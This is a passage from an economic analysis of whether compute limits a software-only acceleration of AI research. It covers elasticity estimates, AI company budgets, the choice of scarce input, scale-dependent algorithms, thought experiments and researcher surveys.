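| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
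| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The fifth row, which uses a different calculation of compute prices, doesn't fit this description. The elasticity for raw compute falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. With α = 0.5, research would then have a maximum speed of about 325 times today's pace, rather than no maximum. The standard error is small enough to rule out 2.58 but not 1. So the conclusion that compute and labour are substitutes depends on how one measures chip prices, and the price data involve guesses about which chips each company was using.

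Whitfill also accepted that the first version omits the effect of better algorithms, which let a company run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips. The effective price of research compute therefore fell faster than the rental price. Correcting for this moves the estimate towards 1. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as Whitfill assumed, and chip prices fall by a factor of 1.5 each year relative to wages, an estimate of 2.58 falls to about 1.4.

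Pay is another source of error, because AI companies give their staff a large part of it in shares. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40 per cent of the total. If the value of shares grew faster than salaries, labour became more expensive than their data show, and their first estimate is too high. But this alone is unlikely to reverse the result. If wages rose fourfold relative to the price of compute in their data, total pay would have had to rise nine times as much as salaries to bring σ down from 2.58 to 1. The estimate for DeepMind alone also supports the result, because the company's accounts give total spending on staff, and σ is still 2.30.

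Using headcounts probably causes an error in the opposite direction. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and companies may have hired proportionally more of them once they had products to sell. If so, the number of researchers grew more slowly than the headcount, compute per researcher grew faster, and the first estimate is too low.

Wages and compute per employee may also rise together without either causing the other. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, companies will offer them higher wages and also give them more chips. Whitfill and Wu try to address this by using the general level of skilled wages where each company is based as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects wages for reasons unrelated to how well researchers use compute. The results hardly change, but the instrument is a little weak in the second version by the usual statistical standard. General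 wage levels and the size of AI models also both tend to rise over time, so the instrument may not separate their effects.

The estimate assumes that companies can choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, but Whitfill conceded that they may not be able to. A company that is already doubling its staff every year may find it costly to hire even faster, and large buyers of chips get discounts. Hiring costs and chip discounts may have changed over the years, which would bias the estimate.

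The published standard errors are probably too small as well, because four companies are too few for the method used to calculate them.

### Which version Whitfill and Wu preferred

In the published paper, Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct. But in an earlier draft posted on a forum, they wrote that they would choose near-frontier experiments if they had to choose, and that the evidence had moved them towards thinking that compute could be a major bottleneck for an intelligence explosion.

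Their reason was that adding training compute to the equation lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10. If raw compute were the right input, training compute should not matter once prices are included, so the estimate should not change. They admitted that this argument was far from conclusive, since adding a variable can make an estimate worse if the equation is wrong both with and without it.

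The test is weak in these data because research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute. Training compute was therefore bound to explain most of the variation in research compute, leaving little for prices to explain. The estimate would probably have changed a lot even if raw compute were the right input. There may be good reasons to prefer near-frontier experiments, but they have to come from knowledge of how AI research works.

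The study is still valuable as the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research directly. Its most useful result may be that the estimate depends so heavily on how the input is defined. The data are too weak to show either that compute imposes no ceiling, as the estimate of 2.58 implies, or that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing, as the estimate of −0.10 implies.

### OpenAI's budget and the weight on compute

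Company spending is more informative about α, which is compute's share of today's research spending if companies minimise their costs. Whitfill cites reports that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. These figures give an α of 0.59, not far from Davidson's 0.5.

But the answer depends on which spending is counted. For compute, the table uses either the reported $1 billion or the $4.5 billion that went to everything except final training runs. For labour, it uses either salaries alone or $1.75 billion, which would be total pay if salaries were 40 per cent of it.

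| Research compute | Labour | α | Maximum speed at ρ = −0.4 | Maximum speed at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.75 billion | 0.36 | 13 | 157 |
| $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14 |
| $4.5 billion | $1.75 billion | 0.72 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| $4.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.87 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The broader definition of research compute is closer to the term's usual meaning in this literature, since it includes the experiments that OpenAI probably counts as training. It may be too broad, because it also includes synthetic data and unreleased models. The salary figure may include people who do no research, which would make the true α higher. OpenAI's budget suggests a weight on compute above one half, and therefore lower ceilings than Davidson's at any ρ.

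Newer figures support the same conclusion. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

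Staff costs are harder to find, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over 12 months. Revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the company must have had at least 5,000 employees. Labour would have cost as much as this compute only if the average employee cost more than about $2 million a year, and only some of that labour cost was for researchers. Some of the compute was for final training runs, but if these took only a small share, as at OpenAI, α is probably above one half here too.

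The same filing allows a small test of Greenblatt's argument about budgets. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold. Revenue grew 14-fold and revenue per employee grew nearly fivefold, so the number of employees grew about threefold. This estimate is very rough because the figure for revenue per employee compares 12-month periods. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by roughly two thirds. Compute's share of the budget went up unless the average cost of an employee rose by as much. Pay in shares may well have risen that much, because the company's value grew enormously. With raw compute as the input, a rise in compute's share would be the opposite of what a CES formula with a negative ρ and a fixed α predicts.

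Such budgets are hard to interpret. As Tom's Hardware notes, Anthropic says in the filing that it has consistently had less compute than its customers wanted, so compute's share of spending understates its importance.

The other, more recent difficulty is that AI systems now do much of the work, and companies record the cost of running them as compute, although it belongs under labour in the CES formula. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how much any company spends on such internal use. Whitfill and Wu could treat labour as human labour because their data end in 2024, but anyone who extends the study to 2026 will have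 to divide compute spending between experiments and AI labour.

### Asking the companies

Because accounts provide so little evidence about σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

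The answers would help estimate some parameters. Doubling both inputs multiplies the pace by 2^λ whatever the elasticity, so the answer for that case would show how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Comparing the answers for labour and compute would show which input has the greater weight.

But doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal much about ρ. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, it would make progress 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0, 1.40 times at −0.2 and 1.38 times at −0.4. Managers cannot judge differences this small, even though lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 introduces a limit on progress of about 6 times its current speed.

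Larger changes would be more informative. If a company gave some teams a tenth of their usual compute, their progress would fall to 32 per cent of normal at ρ = 0, 28 per cent at −0.2 and 24 per cent at −0.4. To detect these differences, the company would need many teams, enough time for them to adapt, and a reliable way to measure each team's progress.

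## Whether the scarce input is compute or experiments

Whitfill and Wu got opposite estimates of σ from the same companies because they tried two definitions of the input that labour has to replace. Davidson has proposed another, which could make σ irrelevant to whether progress accelerates. The three candidates are:

- *Raw compute*, K: the number of calculations the research chips can do.
- *Experiments at a fixed capability level*, A · K. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality.
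- *Near-frontier experiments*, K/T, where T is the compute of the largest current training run. The cost of one experiment is a fixed fraction of T, such as 1 per cent.

A hypothetical company's research chips supply 1,000 units of compute a month. Training a model as good as GPT-2 takes 1 unit. The largest training run takes 10,000 units, and a near-frontier experiment, at 1% of that, takes 100. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold and the company buys no new chips, AI labour also rises tenfold, because each artificial researcher needs a tenth of the compute. The table shows the effect on research effort with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4.

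| Scarce input | Monthly supply before | Monthly supply after | Research effort after | Maximum as software keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1,000 units | 1,000 units | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Experiments at GPT-2's level | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times | none |
| Near-frontier experiments, same training runs | 10 | 10 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Near-frontier experiments, training runs a tenth the size | 10 | 100 | 10 times | none |

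Raw compute and near-frontier experiments give the same answer as long as the company keeps its training runs the same size.

### When better software multiplies both inputs

In the Forethought note, Davidson argues that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. The compute bottleneck objection assumes that one essential input stays fixed, but on his view no essential input does.

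He put the point to Whitfill in an online exchange about the regressions. The CES formula has constant returns, which means that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. If A multiplies experiments and AI labour alike, it can therefore come out of the formula as a common factor:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A · K, A · K_inf/c)^λ = θ · A^(φ + λ) · F(K, K_inf/c)^λ

With a fixed stock of chips, the last factor is constant, and growth is explosive if φ + λ > 1, whatever σ is. When A raised only the supply of labour, this condition applied only if the inputs were substitutes. If they were complements, explosive growth required φ > 1.

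The speed of improvement depends heavily on which input is scarce. Consider a case with φ = 0.6, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, where AI labour starts at the level of today's human labour and software improves threefold a year. If raw compute is the scarce input, the first tenfold gain takes two years and a 100,000-fold gain takes 45. If the scarce input is experiments at a fixed capability level, the same gains take 1.1 and 1.5 years, and the formula reaches infinity almost immediately afterwards. In reality, physical limits and the time experiments take would intervene first.

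The elasticity σ still affects the speed of research. If automation multiplied labour by 900 overnight, research would become 4.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 30 times as fast at ρ = 0. But σ would no longer determine whether progress accelerated after that.

This does not guarantee an explosion, because the new definition also changes the estimate of r, the return to research, from past data. Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of 0.96 from OpenAI's growth in staff and raw compute. If the real input was A · K, OpenAI's research effort grew much faster than they assumed. Adding software's growth rate of 1.1 to compute's 1.3 raises the weighted growth rate of effort from 1.15 to about 1.9, which lowers r to about 0.6. That is below the threshold of 1, so progress would slow down. Their other estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, don't need this correction because they measure effort directly,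 by the number of published papers.

When σ = 1, replacing K with A · K doesn't change the conclusion. The extra power of A can move from F into φ, so the two versions are the same equation with different labels. The choice between K and A · K determines the conclusion only if compute and labour are complements.

### Separate efficiencies for experiments and labour

Most experiments train models, whereas artificial researchers run on finished ones, and an improvement may help one more than the other. Davidson therefore suggested giving each its own efficiency, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for cognitive labour:

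dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

Whitfill found that if σ is below 1, the slower input limits research effort, so labour efficiency explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1 (or if φ_cog alone is above 1, the implausible case in which human researchers would have been enough). If σ is above 1, one sum above 1 is enough, because the faster input can make up for the slower one. Whitfill said that the result had changed his mind and that complementarity matters only if some kinds of efficiency explode and others do not.

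Suppose λ is 0.4, φ_cog is 0.8 and φ_exp is 0.4, so that λ + φ is 1.2 for labour and 0.8 for experiments. If the two inputs are complements, both efficiencies keep rising, but their percentage growth rates keep falling. If they are substitutes, both efficiencies explode.

Unequal gains also matter over shorter periods. If labour becomes ten times as efficient and experiments only twice as efficient, research effort rises 3.9-fold at ρ = −0.4. It rises 2.4-fold if experiments become no more efficient, and tenfold if they improve as much as labour.

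Some algorithmic advances improve the efficiency of training and running a model unequally, or improve one while worsening the other. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs, which makes large models cheaper to run. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that it saved no training compute in his team's tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that teaching reasoning models to think at length was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but made them substantially more expensive to run.

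Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, reduces the compute needed for training more than the compute needed for running the model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute and 40 per cent fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its parameters, distillation cut training compute by a factor of about 33 and running compute by a factor of only 1.7. The training figure leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

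The efficiency of running artificial researchers and the efficiency of running experiments may become more closely linked. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so much of an experiment's compute is spent running a model. Anything that reduces the compute needed to run artificial researchers would then reduce the compute needed for these experiments too. Equal growth in the two efficiencies is a reasonable first guess, but if researchers and experiments are complements, the conclusion depends on the efficiency that grows more slowly.

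### Why efficiency cancels near the frontier

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that cheap experiments on old models are no use, and that only near-frontier experiments count.

Better software does not raise their number, K/T. As Whitfill and Wu note, it increases the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training run in the same proportion, so A cancels:

(A · K)/(A · T) = K/T

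Each experiment now trains a better model for the same compute, but so does the largest training run, so the experimental models are as far behind the frontier as before.

The cancellation depends on the company using every efficiency gain to train a more capable model. As both Davidson and Whitfill noticed, it could instead hold capability fixed and train equally capable models with less and less compute. T then falls as A rises, and the number of near-frontier experiments grows in proportion to A. The condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1. If the company instead split each tenfold efficiency gain equally between greater capability and smaller training runs (a factor of 3.2 each), the condition with complements would be φ + 0.5λ > 1.

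Keeping its best model at a fixed level of capability gives the company more artificial researchers but not smarter ones. Davidson suggests that it could do this for a while, then use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence, or use its very efficient algorithms to train a model with far more compute. This would work only if methods developed on shrinking training runs still worked when the runs grew again. A company with close competitors might also be unwilling to stop improving its best model.

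Companies sometimes shrink their training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's habit of raising training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. OpenAI still meant GPT-5 to be its best model, so it was not holding capability fixed. But the case shows that the size of the largest run is partly a choice, and that a company can make progress while running more experiments relative to that size.

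### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Smaller training runs have another drawback if the best algorithms work well only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether algorithms depend on scale in this way by training small language models of several designs and sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each pair of designs, the researchers measured how much more compute the worse one needed to match the better one.

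Most improvements since 2017 gave small gains that did not depend on scale. A modern Transformer and one without four of these improvements got better with compute at almost the same rate. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the factor of 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

The advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better division of compute between model size and training data. Together these make up 88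 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain they can account for. At the scale of their own experiments, the total gain was only about 20-fold.

Part of the historical growth in A may therefore have come from companies building bigger models with the same few algorithms. This part would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates, using figures from an earlier version of the study, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months if training compute grew as it did historically, but only every 13 months if it stayed at 10^18 operations. Even the slower growth came almost entirely from the Transformer.

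This affects the maximum-speed calculation, because the maximum is a multiple of today's pace. If today's pace would fall by nearly half without larger training runs, a maximum speed of 6 would be only a little over 3 times the pace researchers now measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list training compute as a possible bottleneck, separate from compute for experiments and for running artificial researchers.

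It's unclear how reliable the result is. Ho points out that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The total is also sensitive to the details. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold, although the share that depends on scale is about the same. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in data or in training after the initial phase, and Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain why capabilities improved in the year before February 2026, when, as Ho notes, training compute didn't grow much.

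The Forethought notes add that the result could even make an explosion more likely. If larger scales reveal new algorithms, and an explosion began after compute had grown by another few orders of magnitude, researchers might find many algorithms that are useless today. But these would be a one-time gain from the earlier growth in chips, and researchers on fixed hardware would eventually run out of them.

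### Predicting large runs from small ones

Even if the best algorithms work mainly at scale, researchers may not need large experiments to find them. Gundlach and colleagues discovered that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale by comparing trends across several model sizes, all under 30 million parameters. Their extrapolation to 2017 levels of compute gives a 77-fold advantage, close to an independent estimate of 60-fold.

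Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If a method's advantage grows as a power of compute and researchers misjudge the exponent by 0.1, their prediction for five orders of magnitude more compute will be wrong by a factor of 3.2. That error wouldn't matter for an invention as good as the Transformer, but most improvements are worth less than a factor of two.

The best-documented failure concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to recommend putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes work about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the gap between them widens at larger scales. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the runs, but also to leaving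 some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up length for every run. More careful researchers could have avoided the last two problems without more compute, so the case is evidence for both sides.

Other failures are harder to blame on carelessness. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering out poor training data may be one of them. The Forethought notes cite a study in which filtering helped small runs but became harmful once there was enough compute.

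Some methods also start to work only above a certain model size, so small experiments may miss them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successes, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Testing this method on a model as weak as GPT-2 would have shown no trend to extrapolate. Small experiments are therefore most useful for methods that improve gradually with model size.

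Josephson concludes from such cases that a software-only explosion would be difficult. His team reviewed the literature and tested several techniques on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at any scale together reduced compute by a factor of 3.5, while he estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. But the team classified techniques mostly from the literature, without testing them at several scales. Multi-query attention, one of its main examples, is also weak evidence that discoveries need large experiments, because its benefit is lower memory use, which an engineer can calculate without training anything.

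Whitfill and Wu model the quality of extrapolation as a factor x, which makes the number of useful experiments x · K/T. If researchers can learn as much from a run at a thousandth of the frontier scale as from a full one, x is 1,000. A constant x has no effect on whether progress accelerates. But if AI researchers raised x a hundredfold, by learning to rely on much smaller runs, the ceiling would also rise a hundredfold.

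To remove the ceiling, x would have to keep rising along with A. If software became 100,000 times as efficient while the largest training run still took 10^26 operations, roughly the present size according to the Forethought notes, an experiment that once took 1 per cent of the largest run would have to shrink to a ten-millionth of that run, or 10^19 operations. With the new algorithms, that would still produce a model as good as 10^24 operations produce today, which is the same as holding the capability level of experiments fixed. The disagreement between the two definitions is therefore about whether experiments on models of today's quality could guide the design of models with 10 million times as much effective compute, and no published evidence covers a gap that large.

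### Ten years of near-frontier experiments

Davidson uses history to argue against the near-frontier definition. Over the past ten years, he says, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. Software progress did not slow down, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

A reader replied that the number of experiments each company runs is what matters. A company that goes from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 million can still spend half the model's cost on experiments. If each experiment costs a thousandth as much as the model, that budget pays for 500 experiments in both cases. The industry as a whole may run fewer experiments, and companies share less of what they learn, but no single company has to run fewer.

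Davidson answered that companies had probably scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute. He wasn't confident, but he guessed that in 2015 the biggest runs took far less than 10 per cent of a company's compute, and that this was no longer true. The figures for 2024 suggest that companies could still run many small experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4.5 billion that year on research and development compute outside final training runs. That would have paid for at least 900 experiments at 1 per cent of the cost of the largest run, although not all of it went to experiments.

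In a related reply, Josephson says he thinks mid-scale experiments, on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, are probably enough to identify most of the algorithms that need scale. Such experiments are small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. This explains why progress didn't slow, and it also weakens the claim that experiments have to stay at a fixed fraction of the frontier. If a certain absolute scale is enough, companies can run more of these experiments as they grow and their software improves.

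The near-frontier definition also fits the history of company budgets better than raw compute. Davidson guesses that research labour grew about a hundredfold in ten years, but perhaps only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour raises compute's share of research spending from 50 to 72 per cent if the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant and compute and labour start with equal weights. OpenAI's 2024 budget is compatible with that increase, depending on which spending is counted.

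So the history doesn't refute the near-frontier definition, at least for individual companies. It doesn't confirm the definition either, because progress would also have stayed steady if companies had learned to rely on smaller experiments. A better test would be a company whose largest runs grew much faster than its research compute for several years. If its software kept improving at the same rate, near-frontier experiments could hardly be the bottleneck.

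### Research that needs few experiments

Even if experiments are scarce, they limit progress only where researchers need them. Two of the alternative routes Davidson suggested, better scaffolding and model-generated training data, may need few experiments.

Scaffolding requires no new training run. Ho lists rough 2023 estimates by Davidson and others that a single technique for improving a finished model usually helped as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. At the top of that range, a 100,000-fold gain would take between three and four such techniques if their gains multiplied in full. But these gains may overlap as much as those Gundlach and colleagues measured. Testing a scaffold also uses inference compute, because researchers have to run the model on realistic tasks.

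Better data looks more promising. Ho thinks it may account for most recent software progress, and suggests that AI researchers might cause an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, such as realistic programming tasks with automatic checks. Writing these tasks takes a lot of thought but little compute.

Generating data takes more compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 20 per cent of its compute to generate synthetic data, 35 per cent for experiments, and only 5 to 10 per cent to run its artificial researchers. If that company gave up experiments and used those chips to generate data, it would get less than three times as much data. Further growth would have to come from models that need less compute to run. Data generation therefore resembles experiments at a fixed capability level, since the same chips can produce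 more data as software improves.

It is then unclear how long more data keeps helping. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's newsletter argues that by the time companies automate AI research, they will have spent tens of billions of dollars on reinforcement learning environments and taken most of the easy gains. Distillation is similarly limited because, according to Ho, it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't by itself let a company go beyond its best model. It could therefore let a company run more artificial researchers and more experiments at a fixed level of capability, while near-frontier experiments stay as scarce as before. Ho also allows that which data is best may depend on scale, as the study of filtering suggests. A company would then have to check its new data with large training runs.

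## Whether the CES formula holds far outside observed inputs

The maximum-speed calculation applies the CES formula, which fits modest changes in the mix of inputs, to thousands or millions of times today's labour. In the Forethought note, Davidson calls this extrapolation "truly heroic". He says the ratio of labour to capital usually varies only about twofold in the data, and economists use CES mainly because it is mathematically convenient.

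Capital per worker may vary less than twofold in comparisons between factories. For example, if wages are 50 per cent higher in one area than in another and σ is 0.5, plants in the higher-wage area use only 22 per cent more capital per worker.

### Two formulas that agree today

Different formulas can fit the same narrow range of data. The first formula in the table is CES with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. In the second, 98 per cent of today's progress follows that formula, and the other 2 per cent comes from research that needs no experiments and grows in proportion to labour.

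| Labour, as a multiple of today's | Pace under CES | Pace with 2 per cent free of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| 1.41 | 1.182 | 1.187 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 20,000 |

Over the twofold range in the first two rows, the formulas differ by less than half a per cent, which no study of factories or AI companies could detect. At a thousandfold increase, they differ by a factor of five, and only one has a ceiling. The error could also go the other way, since extra labour might stop helping at three times today's amount, and data from a twofold range would not show it.

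The history of AI covers a much wider range. By Greenblatt's figures, compute per researcher has grown at least 10,000-fold since 2012, so a thousandfold increase in labour on today's chips would return it to its level of eight to ten years ago. This makes the extrapolation less extreme than it looks if raw compute is the scarce input, although nobody has good data on prices and budgets from that time. But the extrapolation is as extreme as Davidson says if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Davidson guesses that labour per experiment has risen 10- to 100-fold in a decade, and a further thousandfold rise would go beyond what has been observed.

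### One slow researcher, an abacus and slow aliens

Greenblatt tested the formula on imaginary companies. One has all the compute of a modern AI company but only a single researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in Bob's world could apply the formula with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. That conclusion is clearly wrong, because today's companies, with the same compute, make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob's company would.

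The mistake is in the starting point. Suppose a real company has 1,000 such researchers at normal speed and α = 0.5 describes that company. Bob then supplies one ten-thousandth of its labour. Under the formula, his pace is about 1/1,900 of the company's, and unlimited labour could speed him up more than 10,000-fold.

A hypothetical company has today's staff, but its only computer is a man with an abacus. Because the CES formula treats compute and labour alike, someone there could argue that modern chips, about 10^16 times as fast, would speed up AI progress less than sixfold. Greenblatt took this as a sign that either ρ is closer to zero than the low ceilings require or the formula is wrong.

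Davidson replied that people in those worlds would notice which input was missing. A company with only an abacus would gain almost nothing from another AI researcher, and Bob's company would pay almost nothing for more chips, because Bob can't use the ones he has. An α of 0.5 fits neither company. Davidson thinks it roughly fits real ones. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers still want more compute, so he thinks neither input is a hard bottleneck now. A reader objected that companies may hire famous researchers partly to impress investors. Salaries would then overstate what labour contributes to research, and the true ceiling would be lower.

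Greenblatt's third example is harder to answer. It is a company of aliens with OpenAI's resources, who think ten times more slowly than humans and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster than OpenAI's and were all as good as its best researchers should be ten times faster or more. He argues that it would be surprising if the benefits of better labour stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

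In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland develop this into a comparison of three companies. Each has total compute equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Similar to today's companies |
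| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. If so, NormalCorp progresses at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, and the speedup from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should be at least as large. His best guess for that second speedup is about 20 times. The second step deliberately adds more staff than the first, because extra people duplicate more work in a bigger company.

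The CES formula doesn't have this symmetry. Measured by hours and headcount alone, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, SlowCorp is 57 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 5 times faster. When inputs are complements, dividing labour by some factor always hurts more than multiplying it by the same factor helps. The two effects are equal only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ = 0. Someone who finds the symmetry obvious is therefore assuming ρ = 0, and needs a separate reason for that assumption.

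Greenblatt and Lifland's reason is that we don't know where we are on the curve. Aliens who work more slowly than we do but have the same chips could run the same thought experiment, with human researchers in the role of AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to predict little benefit from such researchers. Unless we have evidence that extra labour stops helping just above the human level, we should expect an increase from that level to speed up progress about as much as a similar decrease would slow it.

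They accept that such evidence could exist. If a farmer has land and water in balance, cutting the water to a hundredth would ruin the wheat crop, while supplying a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that AI companies are balanced in this way, because the compute available for research has changed so much since AlexNet.

Davidson thinks we have some evidence of our position. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, the slow aliens couldn't write code fast enough to use their chips, so they wouldn't ask for more, whereas human researchers do. But he concedes that more compute would probably help the aliens too. They could search automatically through thousands of network designs, or run every experiment at large scale. Evolution similarly produced brains through a huge number of trials with almost no thought. He thinks the alien example is probably the strongest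 argument against the near-frontier version of CES, though a defender could still insist that the aliens would have no use for more chips.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that SlowCorp would struggle partly because AI companies developed their methods for a different mix of labour and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, which is too short for a normal large training run. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have built highly parallel training and automated most of its testing, and would do much better. AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit, so a guess based on SlowCorp's difficulties overstates the gain from automation. I find this the most useful objection because it explains how the intuition about SlowCorp could be right while the estimate of AutomatedCorp's gain is still too high.

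### More researchers, faster ones and better ones

Artificial researchers might also think faster and have better ideas than today's staff, which an elasticity based on headcounts doesn't measure.

Making researchers think faster causes less duplicated work than adding researchers, because a faster researcher can use the result of each step in the next. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper therefore applies its parallelisation exponent of 0.6 only to the number of researchers. With Cobb-Douglas and α = 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, so progress is about 15 times as fast overall. At ρ = −0.4, the same workforce would make progress only 4.3 times as fast, because there is a ceiling on the speedup. Faster thinking brings a laboratory closer to that ceiling than more researchers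 do, but doesn't raise it.

Better judgement might raise the maximum speed of progress. If researchers choose experiments well enough to learn three times as much from each one, the effect is the same as tripling their compute, and the maximum speed triples. With a thousand times today's labour and ρ = −0.4, progress would then be 13 times as fast as today instead of 4.9 times. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether to count good judgement as extra labour or as better use of compute, and the choice can matter as much as σ. Davidson counts it as labour and raises his estimate of ρ to allow for it.

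### What AI researchers expect

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, collects several small surveys. The last row of the table comes from interviews that Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes in more detail.

| Respondents | Number | Hypothetical change | Typical answer for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 8 | Everyone as good as the company's best, compared with everyone as good as its median | 6.25 times |
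| Respondents to a Twitter poll | 185 | Ten times the compute | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the upper end |
| AI safety researchers | 6 | Ten times the compute | 1.18 times |
| The same safety researchers | 6 | A tenth of the compute | 0.6 times |
| Current and former staff of frontier AI companies | 5 | 30 AI copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast | About 5 times |

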